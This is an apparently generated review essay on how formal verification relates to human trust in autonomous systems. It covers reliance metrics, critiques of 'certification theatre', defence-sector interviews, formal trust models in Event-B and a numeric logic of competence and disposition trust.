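Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, recommends measuring trust both by asking people about it and by observing what they do with the system. Questionnaires can cover how competent, honest and well-meaning people think a system is, while logs can record how often they use it, override it or complain. She also wants studies that follow people for weeks or months, since trust changes with experience.

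Israelsen and Ahmed consider behaviour a more objective measure of trust than what people report. People rate their trust inconsistently, and two people may feel different levels of trust while doing the same thing. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not match what they reported. A survey in which people say that a proof reassures them would therefore be weak evidence of how they will use the system.

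Behaviour can be a misleading measure of trust too, because people rely on systems for other reasons. One of Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's participants said that when you are tired and overloaded, it is "quite nice to go with it". An operator may also switch off a perfectly working alert because it is too loud.

Neither measure shows on its own whether trust is calibrated. For that, researchers have to compare people's reliance with the system's performance, and count two kinds of mistake separately:

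```
over-reliance   =  wrong outputs that people accept  /  all wrong outputs
under-reliance  =  correct outputs that people reject  /  all correct outputs
```

Over-reliance is especially hard to measure with verified systems. If an alert fails once in 10,000 times, an experimenter has to stage failures to measure over-reliance. But if there are too many staged failures, participants will learn to distrust a system that is very reliable.

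### Confidence and the strength of verification

In *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (2022), Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues argue that verification supports trust. They belong to the Verifiability Node, a consortium within a UK research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. They draw on experience with ordinary software, where confidence in a system depends on how strongly engineers can verify it. If engineers could prove that a robot always works reliably and for our benefit, they write, we would be more likely to trust it.

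Reliability alone is not enough to justify trust in a machine that makes its own decisions. Mousavi and colleagues give the example of the robot in *The Terminator*, which we would prefer to be unreliable because it means to hurt people. They call the missing quality "beneficiality", which concerns what a system is trying to do and why. They also mention real systems that secretly polluted more than the law allowed.

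The point resembles the distinction between system trust and operational trust, but goes further, because a system can help its operator and harm everyone else. For example, a delivery drone that saves battery by flying low over bedrooms benefits the delivery company but disturbs residents. Before engineers can prove that a system is beneficial, someone has to decide who should benefit. Once that is decided, some of the proof is possible, since engineers can already check that an agent program never intends an action it believes will lead to harm.

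The argument's weak point is that it describes engineers' confidence. Decades of experience may show that engineers trust software more after strong verification, but most operators and passengers cannot read a proof and would have to rely on the engineers' confidence. Israelsen and Ahmed's account of trust suggests how this could work, since one of its four components is institution-based trust, the belief that suitable rules are in place. For example, an airline passenger who has never seen an aircraft's certificate may still board because a regulator has seen it.

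Mousavi and colleagues propose a "verified autonomy store" that would check components when developers submit them and again as they change. Each package would include its models, properties and evidence. Users could then rely on the store's reputation, provided its checks justified it. The paper presents the store as a vision and does not test whether people would trust its components.

### Explanation and recourse

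Some researchers argue that, besides verification, appropriate trust requires that the system can explain its decisions and that anyone it harms can get compensation. Compensation might come through the courts or from insurance. New Zealand's public accident scheme, for example, already covers personal injuries without requiring proof of fault.

These conditions cover situations that a proof does not address. Suppose a drone turns left when its operator expected it to turn right. Even if the proof shows the turn was safe, the operator may switch to manual control unless the drone can report that it detected another aircraft on the right. If one of the proof's assumptions fails, the proof no longer applies, and if the drone then injures someone, the victim needs compensation. A record of why the drone turned would also help settle the claim.

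When Teach and Shortliffe surveyed physicians in 1981 about computer systems that give medical advice, the physicians ranked the ability to explain that advice as the most important feature and did not demand perfect accuracy.

It is less clear that everyone needs explanations, since people ride in lifts and take medicines without knowing how they work. An explanation seems most useful to an operator who has to decide when to take over, but a persuasive but wrong one can do harm. Recourse matters most to bystanders, who never chose to rely on the drone. Verification also supports both explanation and recourse, because engineers can prove that the software records the reason for each decision.

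### The charge of certification theatre

One of Salehi Fathabadi's (2026) objections to the step from proof to trust is that verification is static, whereas human trust rises after successes, falls after failures and may recover. She directs this objection mainly at formal models that treat trust as a condition that must always hold. She argues that if engineers prove that users' trust never changes, they have proved that it cannot respond to evidence, which makes the system less trustworthy.

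This is a good objection to such models, but it has less force against a proof about the collision alert, which is not about trust. The theorem can stay the same while an operator's trust rises and falls. The objection still shows why one announcement at launch is not enough. An operator who sees a late alert in the third month needs to find out whether an assumption failed, and the original certificate does not contain that information.

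Her other main objection is to certificates that only experts can understand. She calls it "certification theatre" when a system meets formal requirements but people's concerns about understanding, control and accountability go unanswered. In her example, engineers have verified a medical system for accuracy and fairness. Physicians still distrust it because they cannot tell how it reaches a diagnosis, and administrators hesitate because they do not know who would be liable.

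Verification used for show could also lead people to trust a system too much. A drone might be labelled "formally verified" because its operating-system kernel has been proved to keep programs apart, even though nobody has proved anything about its collision alerts. The label would be true, but most buyers would think it covered more than the kernel.

Salehi Fathabadi, in *The Trust-Safety Divide*, makes a stronger claim, that proofs of safety "consistently fail to translate into human trust", but the evidence does not support it. She cites surveys in which only 44% of people felt comfortable with businesses using AI and 91% of organisations doubted that they were ready to use it safely. Neither figure distinguishes verified systems from unverified ones. Her example of train operators overriding a verified control system because they cannot understand its decisions is hypothetical. The paper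 also lists, as an open research question, how to find out whether verification improves real trust, which is a fairer account of what is known.

Her proposed remedy, Participatory Verification, would involve the people affected from the start. They would help to choose the requirements, challenge the assumptions and interpret the results. Engineers would also specify how trust should respond to evidence, roughly like this:

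```
G ( the user receives new evidence  →  F the user's trust adapts appropriately )
```

The formula needs a deadline. A deeper problem is that engineers cannot make people obey a formula the way they can make software obey one. If the formula describes users, it is an assumption that only studies of users can support.

Salehi Fathabadi illustrates the remedy with vehicles that coordinate at road junctions. The formula describes how much the vehicles should trust traffic signals, so the example doesn't cover human trust, which is the harder case. Another formula requires a "comprehensible" explanation for every routing decision, and someone would have to test which explanations real passengers can understand. The proposal also divides responsibility for each outcome among the agents involved, in shares that add up to 1. If two vehicles and a signal controller cause a jam, their shares might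 be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. This could help with recourse, though the proposal doesn't say how to calculate the shares efficiently.

She says that the example is an illustration and that she has neither implemented nor tested the method. She also acknowledges that a few representatives would have to speak for perhaps millions of users with conflicting values. But engineers could carry out the simplest part of the remedy without any new logic, by showing drone operators the list of assumptions before starting the proof and asking which ones fail in practice.

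### Ten interviews in defence and security

Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard asked people who work with automated systems what their trust rests on. Over a year, they held ten hour-long interviews with pilots, officers, engineers and analysts from UK defence and security. They found three ways of talking about trust:

- **Absolute trust** is complete and unquestioning. It was more common among less senior people, mostly in land forces, whose training teaches them to follow orders. One participant described trusting something "because I'm told to".
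- **Interactional trust** is conditional and changes with use. It was typical of people in technical, security and intelligence roles.
- **Self-based trust** rests on a person's own ability to check the system and take over. It was typical of pilots.

A proof would probably affect these groups differently. It could affect the soldiers in the first group through a commander who approves the system, whether or not they hear about the proof. A pilot might care more about the proof's limits. One helicopter pilot asked how the system communicates failure and whether its performance declines gradually or suddenly.

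The interviews give verification some support. One participant wanted a system that had gone through several stages of verification and validation, could explain itself, and could be overridden. Supporters of explanation recommend a similar combination, but the participant could easily have meant testing by "verification". Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard conclude that verifying a system's technical reliability is not enough by itself to ensure trust.

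They also report that knowledge of mathematical verification can increase users' confidence. The quotations they give as support are about knowing how a system works, what it is doing and why, and none mentions a proof. Ten interviews in one sector, with no comparison group, also could not establish such an effect.

Two remarks in the interviews suggest that informing people may not be enough to calibrate their trust. A software engineer who works with underwater vehicles and knows how they are programmed still catches themselves treating the vehicles like sheepdogs with some basic intuition. Another participant said that many operators do not understand probabilities, graphs or numerical values, and suggested more meaningful visual indicators. For such operators, a light that shows whether the proof's assumptions hold would probably be more useful than a failure probability.

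### Telling people about a proof

Israelsen and Ahmed use "assurance" differently from engineers, to mean any property or behaviour of a system that raises or lowers a user's trust. They call formal proofs "hard assurances" and point out that these mostly serve certification and often mean little to users. "Soft assurances" are those that designers create to influence users. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, an earlier version of the survey, grouped verification, certification and explanation as means to the same end. The later division is more useful, because evidence that convinces a certifier may not affect a driver's trust.

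A hard assurance can sometimes become a soft one. The survey describes a robot that accepts instructions in structured English. If the instructions are consistent, its software builds a controller guaranteed to follow them. If they are not, the robot explains which ones conflict. Users thus get some benefit from the formal method without reading a formula. Israelsen and Ahmed caution that this approach does not formally account for how such messages affect trust or behaviour.

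A system can also report its own confidence. In the survey's running example, an unmanned vehicle leading a convoy through a road network while a hostile pursuer looks for it could report its probability of escape to its supervisor. Another system communicates through its driving, slowing down where its learned model predicts a higher risk of collision. A proof about the whole road network would be hard to turn into such immediate signals.

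None of this work measures how a proof affects trust. Mousavi and colleagues argue that there is an effect and Salehi Fathabadi argues against it, but neither reports an experiment that isolates the effect of formal proof. *Verifiably Safe and Trusted Human-AI Systems* (2023) had already called for research that combines formal methods with users' own understanding of trust, and noted that such approaches were less common.

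A suitable experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could assign people at random to four groups, all using the same drone simulator with the same alerts, link failures and green light:

| Group | What its members learn about the alert |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | It passed extensive tests |
| 3 | Engineers formally verified it |
| 4 | Engineers proved that it works whenever the green light is on |

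Comparing groups 2 and 3 would separate the effect of proof from that of any reassuring statement. If group 3 relied on the alert more than group 1 during link failures, the label would be causing overtrust. If group 4 relied on the alert more when the light was on and less when it was off, the proof would be improving calibration. The researchers would need about 97 people in each group, with one staged failure per person, to detect a rise in over-reliance from 40% to 60% by the usual statistical standards.

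In the capture-the-flag experiment, people were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, which suggests that groups 3 and 4 could give very different results. A phrase like "formally verified" leaves people to fill in the details themselves.

*Building high assurance human-centric decision systems* reports a Naval Research Laboratory pilot study of how much help a software agent should give different users. The level of help matters for operational trust because a skilled operator may find constant help irritating, while an overloaded one needs more. The team evaluated the agent's design with synthesised user models, which are programs that imitate how people use the system. These models let designers try many versions with little effort, but they cannot show whether a real operator would come to trust the agent. The study is therefore about how to design helpful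 autonomy rather than whether a proof makes people trust it.

### Formal models of trust

Some researchers have tried to make trust itself part of the formal model. In *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023) define "actual trust". Agent *i* trusts agent *j* with a task only if *i* can verify that *j* is now both able and committed to do it. A delivery vehicle with a flat battery would fail this test even if its record were excellent. They build the model in three stages, adding ability, then knowledge, then commitment.

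Their tool proved that two properties still hold whenever the model records a new trust relationship: no agent trusts itself with a task, and every task has someone who can do it. These are sensible rules for assigning work, but neither concerns what a human customer thinks of the vehicle.

Altamimi, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah develop the idea into a larger model in *Formal Modeling of Trust in AI-Driven Autonomous Delivery Vehicles*. A vehicle starts as untrusted and can receive a task only after the model marks it as trusted. The tool proved about 90% of the required statements automatically. The paper's table lists 131 statements, 117 proved automatically and 13 by hand, which leaves one unexplained. The abstract gives a total of 93.

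The conditions in the model deserve more attention than the count. One is supposed to ensure that a vehicle can do the task it receives. In simplified notation, the printed condition and the one that the description calls for are:

```
Printed:   capabilities(vehicle) ∩ requirements(task) ≠ ∅
Needed:    requirements(task) ⊆ capabilities(vehicle)
```

The printed condition holds if the vehicle has any one of the required capabilities. A van with enough range but no refrigeration could be assigned a delivery of frozen food, unless another part of the model prevents it.

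A second problem would stop all deliveries. The model marks a vehicle as trusted only if the agent trusts no vehicle yet and the vehicle has a recorded commitment. But the model records commitments only for trust relationships that already exist. As printed, these conditions contradict each other, so no vehicle could become trusted. A fleet that never delivers would still satisfy the rule that only trusted vehicles start tasks. The complete model may avoid this problem, and running it in a simulator would quickly show whether a vehicle can become trusted.

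Altamimi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their model in real deliveries and that it represents trust as either present or absent. "Eligible for the task" would describe the property better than "trusted".

Huang and Kwiatkowska come closer to describing human trust with a logic in which trust has a numerical value and depends on what the truster believes. They start from a game in which Alice can invest $10 with Bob, who has $5. Bob can turn the combined $15 into $40, then either share it equally or keep it all. A purely selfish Bob would keep the money, so standard theory predicts that Alice will not invest. In experiments most people do invest, which Huang and Kwiatkowska attribute to trust.

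Their logic separates trust in competence from trust in disposition, or willingness. Let *b*(*s*) be the truster's belief that the world is in state *s*. For each state, *best*(*s*) is the probability of success under the best plan available to the other agent, and *worst*(*s*) is the probability under the worst plan that it might actually follow:

```
competence trust   =  sum over s of  b(s) × best(s)
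disposition trust  =  sum over s of  b(s) × worst(s)
```

Suppose an operator wants a drone to get home safely and is 90% sure that its battery is good. The drone may fly straight home or finish filming first:

| Battery | Operator's belief | Safe return if it flies straight home | Safe return if it films first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Low | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Competence trust is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951, and disposition trust is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.82. If the operator learns that the battery is low, disposition trust falls to 0.10. Trust in this logic changes with evidence, so the objection that formal models treat trust as static does not apply to all such models.

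The logic also defines overtrust exactly. A truster overtrusts an agent if their trust value is higher than an independent source's rating of the agent's trustworthiness. If that rating were 0.75, the operator's trust value of 0.82 would count as overtrust.

No algorithm can check every formula in this logic, but Huang and Kwiatkowska found three restricted versions that a computer can check. The fastest takes a reasonable time even for large models, but covers only beliefs and trust that amount to certainty. As of 2017, they had not built a tool.

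Even a perfect tool would only work out the consequences of the numbers it is given. For the drone, flight records and a proof about the software could help supply the rating *q*. Researchers would still need to learn the operator's beliefs by asking operators or watching what they do.
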